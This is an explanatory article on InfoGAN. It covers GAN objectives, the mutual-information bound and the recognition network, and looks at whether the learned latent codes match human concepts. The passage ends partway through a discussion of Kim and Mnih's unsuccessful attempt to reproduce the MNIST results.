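# Do information-maximising latent codes such as InfoGAN's match human concepts?

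## What would it mean for a code learned without labels to match a human concept?

InfoGAN (Information Maximizing Generative Adversarial Networks) is a method for training a neural network to turn a list of random numbers into a picture. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, added to the usual training the requirement that a few of the input numbers, called the latent code, be recoverable from the picture. When they trained a network this way on handwritten digits without labels, one number in the code came to control which digit appeared, and another controlled how far the digit leaned.

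The requirement includes nothing about digits or slant, so a code could be perfectly recoverable from an image and still correspond to nothing that people have a word for. Whether such codes match human concepts, and why, depends first on what counts as a match.

Most image classifiers learn from labelled examples. A picture of a seven comes with the label "7", and training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Unsupervised learning uses only the pictures. MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, includes labels, but researchers leave them out when training an unsupervised method. If they use the labels at all, they do so afterwards to check what the network has learned.

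### The adversarial game

InfoGAN builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a scheme from 2014 that trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers, the noise variables, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. The two networks play for opposite ends of one quantity:

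$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images $x$ on the left and over random draws of $z$ on the right. The left-hand average is high when $D$ gives real images values near 1, and the right-hand average is high when $D$ gives generated images values near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it, written $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$. The generator affects only the right-hand average, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. The generator never receives a real image as input and learns only through the discriminator. Training calculates how each pixel of a generated image would have to change to raise the discriminator's score, then adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.

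For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D(x) = P_{\text{data}}(x) / (P_{\text{data}}(x) + P_G(x))$, where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. For an image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, $D(x)$ should be 0.75. In theory, training ends when the two distributions coincide and $D$ is 1/2 everywhere. OpenAI's *Generative models*, a 2016 blog post covering InfoGAN and other projects, warned that in practice the networks can oscillate or the generator can collapse.

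The game scores the generated images as a population. How the generator gets from $z$ to any one of them has no effect on the score, and this is why the inputs of a plain GAN need not mean anything. Suppose a generator has just two noise variables, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve, and suppose $z_1$ sets a digit's slant while $z_2$ sets the thickness of its strokes. Now build a mixed generator, identical except that

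$$\text{slant} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{thickness} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Sums and differences of this kind are again independent and follow the same bell curve, so the mixed generator produces the same images at the same rates, and no discriminator can tell the two generators apart. But in the mixed generator, raising $z_1$ makes a digit both lean further and thicken, and neither input controls slant or thickness alone. OpenAI called the layout of a regular GAN's inputs "underspecified" for this sort of reason. Chen and colleagues wrote that "it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations."

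### Entropy and mutual information

InfoGAN's remedy is to reward the generator for high mutual information between the latent code and the image. Mutual information rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A variable with only one possible value has entropy 0, a fair coin has $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and a code with ten equally likely values has $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one of them reduces the entropy of the other:

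$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Take the ten-valued code and imagine someone trying to work out its value from the generated image alone.

| What the image narrows the code down to | Uncertainty left (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all ten values remain equally likely | 2.30 | 0 |
| Five equally likely values | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Two equally likely values | 0.69 | 1.61 |
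| One value | 0 | 2.30 |

The top row describes a generator whose output does not depend on the code, and the bottom row describes one that InfoGAN has trained successfully. The calculation uses only probabilities, so the result is the same whatever the ten values stand for.

Much of the later research on meaningful codes used a different kind of model, the variational autoencoder or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE has an encoder, which takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, and a decoder, which takes a code and outputs a distribution $p(x|z)$ over images. Training maximises

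$$-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]$$

The right-hand term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The left-hand term is a penalty based on $D_{KL}$, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, often a set of independent bell curves. A VAE's encoder can turn a real photograph into a code, which a plain GAN cannot do, though in 2016 VAE samples tended to be blurrier than GAN samples.

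### Factors of variation and disentanglement

A photograph of a room depends on where the lamps are, what shapes the objects have and what their surfaces are made of. These are factors of variation, the ways in which the data differ. Their effects are mixed together in the pixels, so a change in lighting can be mistaken for a change in shape, as when a shadow looks like the edge of an object. In *Representation Learning*, a survey written before GANs existed, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that a good representation should disentangle, or separate, these factors. They thought the data would help, since different factors tend to change independently and only a few change from one moment to the next.

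The same survey distinguished disentangling from invariance. A feature that is invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting to help recognise the object, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that information but stores it separately from the object's shape. Bengio and colleagues preferred disentangling because nobody can say beforehand which factors a later task will need.

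The word "disentangled" is still somewhat vague. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition was widely accepted. Most researchers, they wrote, shared the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the learned representation. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a set of faces, for which a disentangled representation might use separate dimensions for expression, eye colour, hairstyle, glasses and identity. An entangled representation might hold the same information with a little of each in every dimension.

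To see what a code does, researchers usually make a latent traversal. They fix all the noise variables and every code except one, vary that code in steps across its range, generate an image at each step and lay the images out in a row. Chen and colleagues printed several rows per code, each with a different random draw of the fixed inputs. Several rows are needed because a code that thickens one digit and tilts another has no consistent meaning, and a single row would not show this.

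### Three meanings of "match"

Someone who looks at a traversal and says "that one is the slant" has matched a latent dimension to a concept by name. The evidence for such a match is human judgement, which is stronger when several people judge independently and agree. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), participants wrote their own labels for individual dimensions, and the experimenters then marked the dimensions whose labels were consistent across participants. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) makes the human part of the definition. It models a person as an outside observer with a vocabulary of concepts and examines how well the machine's representation aligns with that vocabulary. The same code could therefore match a radiologist's concepts but not a patient's.

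A code matches a concept by prediction when its value tells you which label a person would give the image, so no one needs to look at a traversal. But information can be present and still be hard to extract. The raw pixels of a clear photograph determine whether the sitter wears glasses, yet nobody would say that the pixels match the concept. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) therefore sets a stricter standard, called explicitness. The code must determine the value of the factor, and for categories, a flat boundary through the space of codes must be enough to separate one category from another.

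The strictest meaning is one-to-one correspondence, in which each code tracks one factor and each factor has one code. These are separate conditions. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* calls a representation modular if each dimension conveys information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor is associated with only one or a few dimensions. Compactness is more doubtful as a requirement, because some single ideas need several dimensions. Most people think of an object's orientation in space as one idea, for example, but it takes at least three numbers to write down. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proposes a definition that lets a single factor occupy several dimensions. One-to-one correspondence also requires a list of the factors. People who render synthetic images have this list because they chose the settings, but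 for photographs of real faces someone has to draw it up.

One of InfoGAN's own results is a match in some of these senses but not all. For CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues gave the generator ten codes with ten equally likely values each. They reported that some values of one code signalled the presence of glasses. This code matches by name, because anyone can name glasses. It also matches by prediction to a limited extent, since a face generated with one of those values should be wearing glasses. But the code as a whole does not correspond one-to-one with glasses. If it is fully recoverable from the image, it carries 2.30 nats, and a yes-or-no attribute can account for at most 0.69 of them. The remaining 1.61 nats or more must concern something else in the picture.

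The mixed generator described earlier fails in a different way. A weighted sum of its two inputs predicts slant exactly, but traversing either input changes slant and thickness together. Researchers have devised several numerical scores for disentanglement, partly because of cases like these.

### Where the hope came from

The idea that a network might organise itself by preserving information is older than deep learning. Linsker (1987), in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, proposed that each layer of a perceptual system should transform its input so that the output conveys as much information as possible about the input, subject to constraints and in the presence of noise. By 1988 this principle was called infomax. Linsker's *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* applied it to simple linear cells whose neighbouring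 inputs were correlated. Encouragingly, some of the optimal cells had a centre-surround pattern, excited by signals in the middle of their field and inhibited by signals around it, much as cells in the retina are. In the simplest model, however, the optimum fixed how strongly a cell weighted each spatial frequency but left the phases "completely arbitrary", so cells with quite different patterns of connections conveyed the same amount of information. Linsker removed this ambiguity by making long connections noisier than short ones, a change he motivated by the fact that the branches of biological cells tend to stay local. InfoGAN applies the principle in the other direction, from a code that the designer specifies to an image that must preserve it.

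The other source was the belief that a good generative model contains something like human concepts. Bengio and colleagues suggested that people have named categories because the data already fall into clusters, which brains discover and cultures pass on. If that is right, a learner that finds the statistical structure of the world has a fair chance of finding the named categories. OpenAI argued from compression. A network with about 100 million parameters can squeeze some 200 gigabytes of images into about 100 megabytes of weights only by picking up the most salient regularities, such as edges, backgrounds and types of object. OpenAI expected such models eventually to learn the "natural features" of a dataset. Both arguments make the belief plausible, but neither gives a reason for any one input to line up with any one concept, and Bengio and colleagues left open which training criterion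 would separate the factors.

Chen and colleagues called unsupervised learning ill-posed because the tasks that will matter are unknown at training time. A disentangled representation of faces helps with tasks such as recognising a person, but not with telling whether the number of red pixels in the image is odd or even. To be useful, they wrote, an unsupervised method "must in effect correctly guess the likely set of downstream classification tasks" without seeing them. They called the red-pixel task unnatural, and few people would disagree, but the parity of the red pixels is as definite a property of the image as the presence of glasses. Glasses are the more natural property because people care about them, and an unlabelled set of images reflects what people care about only through whatever led someone to take and collect those pictures.

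## How does InfoGAN make a generator use its codes?

Someone who trains an InfoGAN chooses only how many codes there are and which values each can take, without listing the image properties that people care about. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues chose one code with ten equally likely values and two codes drawn uniformly from between -1 and 1. They hoped the ten-valued code would come to control the digit's identity, and the other two its slant and stroke thickness. They added one term to the GAN objective to make the generator use these codes.

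### An input that can go unused

The generator's input now has two parts, the noise variables $z$ and the latent code $c$, and its output is the image $x = G(z,c)$. On MNIST the input is 74 numbers. Sixty-two are noise, ten hold the ten-valued code, with a 1 in the position of the current value and 0s elsewhere, and the last two are the continuous codes.

Dividing the input this way changes nothing by itself. The discriminator receives the image but not the code behind it, so in a plain GAN $c$ is just more noise. A generator can do perfectly well in the adversarial game with

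$$P_G(x|c) = P_G(x)$$

which means that the images have the same distribution whatever the value of $c$. The simplest generator of this kind multiplies its twelve code inputs by zero. But a generator can also satisfy the equation while responding to $c$. Suppose one noise variable takes the values 0 to 9 with equal probability, and the generator adds it to $c$ and draws the last digit of the sum. While the noise stays fixed, every change in $c$ changes the digit. Yet someone who sees only the image, and does not know the noise, learns nothing about $c$, because every digit is equally likely under every value of the code.

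InfoGAN penalises both of these generators. It subtracts the mutual information between code and image from the quantity that the generator minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I(c;\, G(z,c))$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much the information counts relative to realism. The information is 0 for both generators above. A generator that produced equally realistic images, each of which revealed its ten-valued code, would improve the objective by $2.30\lambda$.

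### A bound in place of the exact value

The new term is easy to write down but hard to calculate. It depends on the posterior $P(c|x)$, the probability of each code value given the image. By Bayes' rule, for a code with separate values,

$$P(c|x) = \frac{P(c)\,P_G(x|c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P_G(x|c')}$$

The designer chose $P(c)$, so it is known. $P_G(x|c)$, the probability that the generator produces image $x$ when the code is $c$, is hard to compute because a GAN produces samples but provides no formula for their probabilities. A program would have to find every setting of the 62 noise variables that produces $x$, repeat this for every value of the code, and start again each time training changed the generator's weights.

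Chen and colleagues replaced the posterior with a guess, $Q(c|x)$, which comes from a neural network called the recognition network. They could do this because of a result from Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, who had shown that any such guess yields a lower bound on the mutual information. The derivation starts from the definition, with the conditional entropy written as an average:

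$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\big[\log P(c'|x)\big]$$

The outer average is over generated images, and the inner one is over code values drawn from the true posterior for each image. Since $\log P = \log Q + \log (P/Q)$, the average splits in two:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\big[\log Q(c'|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

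The last term is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ under $P$. This is the same measure of distance between distributions that appears in the VAE objective. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. Dropping it therefore leaves something that is at most the true information:

$$I(c;x) \;\geq\; H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\big[\log Q(c'|x)\big]$$

The bound falls short of the true information by exactly the dropped term. While the generator is fixed, the true information is also fixed, so any change to $Q$ that raises the bound must bring $Q$ closer to the posterior.

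Barber and Agakov considered communication over a noisy channel, where a sender encodes a signal, noise corrupts it, and a receiver tries to decode it. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder and improving the decoder, keeping the other fixed. In one demonstration, they passed 196-pixel images of the digits 1 and 8 through seven artificial neurons that either fired or did not, and rebuilt recognisable digits from repeated firings. In InfoGAN, the signal is the code, the generator is the channel, and $Q$ is the decoder.

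Mutual information is symmetric, so Chen and colleagues could instead have bounded it by training a network to predict the image from the code. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) explains why that direction is harder. Computing the bound requires the entropy of the variable being predicted, which is usually unknown for natural data. It also requires a workable probability model of that variable, which is difficult to build when the variable has many dimensions. Predicting the code avoids both problems. The code's designer chose its distribution, so its entropy is easy to calculate, and $Q$ has to describe only three variables instead of 784 pixels.

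The bound can miss much of the information. *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) used the same bound to measure how much the images from already trained GANs reveal about the generator's whole input. For three GANs trained on CelebA, a recognition network gave 41, 70 and 104 nats. A method that needed far more computation, because it searched for the input behind each image separately, gave 87, 111 and 155. These are also lower bounds, so the network missed more than half of the information in the worst case. A low value may therefore mean only that $Q$ is a poor decoder. None of these GANs had InfoGAN's extra term, so ordinary training can preserve a great deal of information about the input as a whole, but it does not put that information into a few inputs chosen in advance.

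### Keeping the code that made the image

The bound still contains an average over codes drawn from $P(c|x)$, the very distribution that nobody can calculate. Chen and colleagues removed it with a lemma. For random variables $X$ and $Y$ and a suitable function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim Y|x}\big[f(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim Y|x,\; x' \sim X|y}\big[f(x',y)\big]$$

On the left, we draw $x$ and then draw $y$ given $x$. On the right, we also replace $x$ with $x'$, drawn from the distribution of $x$ given $y$. The average of $f$ does not change, because $(x',y)$ has the same distribution as $(x,y)$.

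In InfoGAN, $X$ is the code and $Y$ is the image. Suppose the generator makes the same ambiguous image, somewhere between a 4 and a 9, a hundred times during training. Sixty of these came from code value 3 and forty from code value 8. A draw from the posterior for this image would give 3 about 60% of the time and 8 about 40% of the time. But the codes that actually produced the hundred images already occur in those proportions. There is no need to draw new ones. The program can remember the code it used for each image and check how much probability $Q$ gives it. This makes the bound

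$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\; x \sim G(z,c)}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c) \;\leq\; I(c;\,G(z,c))$$

and the full InfoGAN objective

$$\min_{G,Q} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, L_I(G,Q)$$

The lemma is less original than its place in the paper suggests. Renjie Liao (2020), in a blog post on InfoGAN, thought it unnecessary because the same formula follows from writing the joint probability of code and image as $P(c)P(x|c)$ instead of $P(x)P(c|x)$. *VOLTA* (2023), which uses the same information term with an autoencoder, attributes the step to the law of total expectation. Barber and Agakov had already made the same exchange in an example about mobile phones, where a base station must work out which bits several users sent at once. Averaging over the bits that could explain a received signal was intractable, so they averaged over bits and the signals they produce instead.

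Chen and colleagues noted that one could also adjust the distribution of the codes during training, which would change $H(c)$. They fixed the distribution for simplicity, so $H(c)$ is a constant and does not affect the updates. For a discrete code, $H(c)$ is also the maximum $L_I$ can reach, so it helps in interpreting the result.

### One round of training

The code that Chen and colleagues released for MNIST trains for 5,000 rounds, with two updates in each.

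The first update changes the discriminator and $Q$ together, while the generator stays fixed. The program takes 128 real images, draws 128 random inputs and generates an image from each. The discriminator scores all 256 images. For the generated ones, $Q$ also outputs its distribution over codes, and the program looks up the probability, or probability density, that $Q$ gave to the code actually used. It then adjusts both networks to lower

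$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big] - \lambda L_I$$

The second update changes only the generator. The program draws fresh inputs, generates new images and adjusts the generator's weights to lower

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log D(x)\big] - \lambda L_I$$

For an image made with code value 3, the program calculates the pixel changes that would raise the discriminator's score, as in a plain GAN, and those that would raise the probability that $Q$ assigns to 3. The first part of the loss, $-\log D(x)$, differs slightly from the formula for $V(D,G)$, in which the generator minimises $\log(1-D(x))$. Both versions push $D(x)$ upwards, but $-\log D(x)$ is much steeper when $D(x)$ is close to zero, so the generator still gets a strong training signal when the discriminator easily identifies its images as fake.

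One update raises $V$ and the other lowers it, but both raise $L_I$. The generator and $Q$ therefore work together on $L_I$, like a sender and receiver, rather than as opponents. However, the generator's update directly raises only the bound, not the information itself. It can do this by putting more information about the code into the image, or by putting that information into a form that this particular $Q$ can decode.

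$Q$ shares most of its layers with the discriminator. On MNIST, they share two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and a layer of 1,024 units. The network then splits into two branches. One produces the discriminator's single number, and the other has a further layer of 128 units and produces the description of the codes. Chen and colleagues shared all the convolutional layers in most of their experiments, so $Q$ added negligible computation. They also observed that $L_I$ always converged faster than the usual GAN objectives.

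### Why Q learns only from generated images

Training $Q$ requires images whose codes are known. Each generated image has a known code, because the code was an input to the generator, but a real image, such as a handwritten seven, has none. Real images influence $Q$ indirectly by helping to train the layers it shares with the discriminator.

Chen and colleagues compared this arrangement to the Wake-Sleep algorithm, a 1995 method for training a generative model alongside a recognition model. In the wake phase, the recognition model infers a code for a real example, and training makes the generative model more likely to produce that example from that code. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces examples from random codes, and training makes the recognition model better at recovering those codes. InfoGAN's update of $Q$ is the same as the sleep-phase update. The information term also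 trains the generator on its own samples, so Chen and colleagues called their method a "Sleep-Sleep" algorithm. A GAN could not run the ordinary wake phase, because that requires the probability $P_G(x|c)$, which a GAN cannot compute.

The supply of generated images for training $Q$ is unlimited. Alemi and Fischer, who trained their recognition networks in the same way, pointed out that such a network should not be able to overfit, since it never has to see the same set of examples twice. But $Q$ is not tested on real images during training, so the quality of its answers on them depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

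### The bound for a ten-valued code

Suppose a generated image usually makes its code clear but not always. For each image one value has a probability of 0.95, and the other nine share the remaining 0.05 equally. Suppose also that $Q$ is calibrated, so it outputs exactly these probabilities and its favourite is right 95% of the time. Then

$$L_I = \ln 10 + 0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{9} \approx 2.303 - 0.049 - 0.260 = 1.994$$

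Most of the loss comes from the 5% of cases in which $Q$ assigns the highest probability to the wrong value. Because $Q$ here equals the posterior, the bound is exact and the true information is also 1.994 nats. The table compares this case with three others.

| What Q outputs | How often its favourite is right | $L_I$ (nats) | True information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every value | No favourite; the image reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |
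| 0.999 for its favourite | 95% | 1.846 | 1.994 |
| 0.95 for its favourite | 95% | 1.994 | 1.994 |
| 1 for its favourite | 100% | 2.303 | 2.303 |

In the second row $Q$ is overconfident. The images are as informative about the code as in the third row, but when the code $Q$ rates most probable is wrong, $Q$ gives the correct one almost no probability, which lowers the bound by 0.148 nats.

### The bound for a continuous code

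If a code can take any value between -1 and 1, its mutual information with the image has no theoretical upper limit. The code's probability density is 1/2 throughout the interval, so its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, but entropy doesn't limit mutual information for continuous variables. If the image determines the code exactly, the information is infinite, because specifying a real number would take infinitely many yes-or-no questions. Alemi and Fischer noted that computers impose a limit in practice. A 32-bit number in this range can carry at most 26 bits, or about 18 nats.

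Now let $Q$ describe the code with a bell curve that has a mean of $\mu(x)$, which the network calculates from the image, and a fixed variance of 1. The logarithm of its density is

$$\log Q(c|x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c - \mu(x)\big)^2$$

Adding the entropy gives

$$L_I = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\mu(x))^2\big] \approx -0.226 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\mu(x))^2\big]$$

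The only part that training can change is the average squared difference between the code and the network's guess. If the image contains no information about the code, the best guess is always 0, and this average is 1/3.

| What the image reveals about the code | True information (nats) | Average squared error | $L_I$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.333 | -0.392 |
| Whether it is positive or negative | 0.693 | 0.083 | -0.267 |
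| Which tenth of the range it lies in | 2.303 | 0.003 | -0.227 |
| Its exact value | Infinite | 0 | -0.226 |

This is a valid bound in every row, but it is useless as an estimate of the information. It is negative even when the code is perfectly recoverable, because a bell curve with a variance of 1 is too wide for the interval. Its density peaks at about 0.40, so $Q$ always gives the correct value less density than the 0.50 it had before anyone looked at the image.

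Training depends on how the value changes from row to row. A generator that reveals only the sign of the code gets three quarters of the available improvement, and one that reveals the correct tenth of the range gets 99% of it, so further precision adds little. For a continuous code, then, "maximising mutual information" amounts to minimising a squared error. Barber and Agakov had pointed out that a Gaussian decoder with constant variance leads to mean-square reconstruction, and *Surreal-GAN* (2022), a method for finding disease-related patterns in medical images, uses the same equivalence to justify its reconstruction loss.

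If $Q$ could also learn the variance, its best standard deviation would match the typical size of its errors, and every tenfold reduction in those errors would add another 2.30 nats to the term, without limit. Another option, suggested by Alemi and Fischer, is to make $Q$ a Beta distribution stretched to cover the interval, which puts no probability outside it. A Beta distribution can be flat, so the bound would be 0 instead of -0.39 for an image that reveals nothing about the code.

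### Did the original InfoGAN fix the variance?

Published accounts disagree about whether InfoGAN's recognition network $Q$ estimates the variance of each continuous code or has it fixed. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues wrote that the network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each continuous code. But Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) wrote in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that Chen and colleagues had fixed the variance at 1, because with a free variance the generator and $Q$ could keep improving the objective indefinitely by making a single code more and more precise.

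The released code shows that Lin and colleagues are right about MNIST. The script that launches the experiment sets `fix_std=True` for both continuous codes, which fixes the standard deviation at 1. The learned standard deviation described in the appendix is the default elsewhere in the code, but the MNIST experiment does not use it. $Q$ still produces a second number for each continuous code, which the program discards.

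For continuous codes, the program's log uses an "entropy" calculated as if the codes came from a standard normal distribution, rather than the true entropy of $\ln 2$. The logged value for each code therefore runs from 0, when nothing is recoverable, to 1/6, when everything is. The difference from the true bound is constant, so it does not affect training, but a reader of the log could easily mistake 1/6 of a nat for a measurement of the mutual information. With $\lambda$ set to 1, as in the script, full recovery of a continuous code improves the objective by only 0.17, compared with 2.30 for the ten-valued code.

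Chen and colleagues' public repository contains only the MNIST experiment, so it is less clear whether they fixed or learned the standard deviation for their other datasets. They wrote that they typically used a smaller $\lambda$ for continuous codes, to keep the information term on the same scale as the rest of the objective. This makes more sense if the standard deviation was learned, because with a fixed one the term can change by only 1/6 and hardly needs shrinking. The values they listed for faces, 0.1 and 0.2, fit that reading. For a model of rotating chairs, however, they set the weight of the continuous code to 10, which would be natural if the standard deviation was fixed and the term was too weak.

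Lin and colleagues also tested giving $Q$ more freedom. They trained an InfoGAN with fixed variances for 288,000 batches on dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, and then let $Q$ learn a full covariance matrix, which describes the variance of every code and how the errors in different codes are related. Training became unstable and stopped early when the matrix lost rank, meaning the variance had shrunk to zero in at least one direction. This sort of failure follows from their argument. But a full covariance matrix allows more freedom than the separate standard deviations in Chen and colleagues' appendix, so the experiment does not show that that version would have failed too.

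## What did the first experiments show, and do the results repeat?

In 2016, Chen and colleagues tested whether training could raise the information bound in practice, and whether the resulting codes would mean anything to a person looking at the images. On MNIST, with one ten-valued code, the bound quickly rose to its maximum of about 2.30 nats.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same code among its inputs. A recognition network tried to read the code from the images, but the generator got no reward for making it readable, and the bound stayed low. They assumed that their recognition network decoded well enough for a low bound to mean that the images contained little information about the code. They acknowledged that a different architecture might preserve more of the code without the reward, although they had not seen this happen.

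### Handwritten digits

The main MNIST experiment combined the ten-valued code with the two continuous codes. Changing the ten-valued code switched between digits most of the time. One continuous code turned the digit from leaning left to leaning right. The other controlled the digit's width, though Chen and colleagues had hoped for stroke thickness. The digits still looked sensible when the experimenters varied the continuous codes from -2 to 2, twice the range used in training. In the ordinary GAN, changing the ten-valued code changed the images with no clear meaning.

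As the two continuous codes changed a digit's slant and width, the generator also adjusted details such as thickness and stroke style, which kept the image looking natural. Chen and colleagues thought this remarkable, and it does improve the images, but it also means that the codes do not quite correspond one-to-one with slant and width.

Chen and colleagues reported one measure of agreement with human labels. After they matched each value of the ten-valued code to a digit, the recognition network classified MNIST digits with a 5% error rate. They did not say how many runs this rate was based on or how much it varied between runs.

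The 2.30-nat bound and the 5% error rate measure different things. The bound reflects only how well the code can be recovered from generated images, while the error rate reflects agreement with the labels people gave to MNIST digits. If a generator used its ten code values for ten degrees of slant, the network could still recover every value, and the bound would still be 2.30 nats. But even the best matching of slants to digits would classify few digits correctly. The match with human labels is also incomplete at 5% error. Chen and colleagues pointed out a case in their own figure where the code value that normally draws a 9 had drawn a 7.

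### Faces, chairs, house numbers and celebrities

Two of the other datasets were computer-rendered faces and chairs. Chen and colleagues picked them because an earlier method, DC-IGN, had learned interpretable codes on them. DC-IGN is a kind of VAE that needs some supervision, because it trains on groups of images known to differ in only one factor. The remaining two datasets were photographs. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street-level pictures, often with parts of the neighbouring digits in view.

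| Data | Codes | Noise variables | What the published traversals show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One ten-valued, two continuous | 62 | Digit, rotation, width |
| Rendered faces | Five continuous | 128 | Horizontal turn of the head, elevation, lighting, width of the face |
| Rendered chairs | Three or four twenty-valued, one continuous | 128 | Rotation, width |
| SVHN | Four ten-valued, two or four continuous | 124 | Lighting, neighbouring digits |
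| CelebA | Ten ten-valued | 128 | Horizontal turn of the head, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

Some entries are uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. For chairs, the main text gives four twenty-valued codes and the appendix gives three. For SVHN, the main text gives two continuous codes and the appendix gives four. The appendix is probably right in both cases, because its counts add up to the total number of generator inputs it lists. The chair generator has 189 inputs, with 60 for the three twenty-valued codes, one for the continuous code and 128 for noise. The SVHN generator has 168, with 40 for the categorical codes, four for the continuous codes and 124 for noise.

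Some of these results are hard to attribute to how the data was prepared. Nobody had labelled the faces as wide or narrow, or deliberately rendered them that way, yet one code smoothly varied their width. SVHN shows each digit under only one lighting condition, so the network was never trained on the same digit in both light and shade. CelebA likewise has no face photographed in several poses, but one code turned the head from side to side in ten steps, one for each of the code's values.

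Other results are weaker than they look in the row of pictures. The rotation code for chairs worked differently for different types of chair, so a given value did not correspond to one fixed angle. The hairstyle images run roughly from less hair to more, and the emotion images from stern to happy, but the ten values of a categorical code have no inherent order. Chen and colleagues said they rearranged the MNIST columns for display, and presumably they did the same with these images.

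### Choosing the runs and the settings

For each face and chair factor, Chen and colleagues trained five times from different random starting points and printed the run "that most resembles prior supervised results". They disclosed this in the captions, explaining that it allowed a direct comparison with DC-IGN. One good run is enough to show that InfoGAN *can* find such a factor, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a user should expect to find it. A factor that turns up in one run in five has a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ chance of appearing at least once in five tries, and one that turns up in half of all runs is almost certain to appear.

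The training settings also differed between factors. On faces, $\lambda$ was twice as large for the turn of the head as for elevation and lighting, and each of the three had its own pair of learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. These three factors therefore came from three differently trained networks. Face width came from the same network as lighting. Chen and colleagues did not show one network that separates all the factors, although each network had five codes available.

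The gap was larger for chairs, where the continuous code's weight was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width, a 200-fold difference. Each chair network had only one continuous code, so a user would have had to choose between rotation and width. Chen and colleagues did not explain how they chose these weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so without looking at the images and knowing which factor they wanted. So although the training used no labels, the choice of settings probably depended on people already knowing the answer.

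The InfoGAN paper also left many codes out of its figures. For SVHN, it showed two of the learned factors, out of at least six codes, and for CelebA it showed four of the ten codes. For chairs, it showed none of the twenty-valued codes. The missing codes may have been as clear as the ones shown or meaningless.

Apart from the MNIST error rate, Chen and colleagues reported no scores and judged their results by eye. No independent raters named the codes. Their claim that InfoGAN's representations match the quality of supervised ones therefore rests on a comparison of selected pictures. This was normal at the time, but it makes later attempts to repeat the work more important.

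### Training InfoGAN again on MNIST

The most discouraging attempt to repeat the results is in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), in which Kim and Mnih propose a rival method based on VAEs. They followed the 2016 set-up for MNIST, with the same numbers of codes and noise variables, but they list half the discriminator learning rate that Chen and colleagues gave. In every run the discriminator eventually broke down and scored all images as real. Kim and Mnih took their results from well before that point.

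Kim and Mnih then printed traversals from five randomly chosen runs. The codes were inconsistent. Different values of the ten-valued code sometimes drew the same digit, and moving a continuous code sometimes turned one digit into another. They also passed real digits through the recognition network and generated new images from the codes it returned, using different noise. The new images often showed a different digit, whereas the noise should have changed only the details if the codes held the digit's identity.

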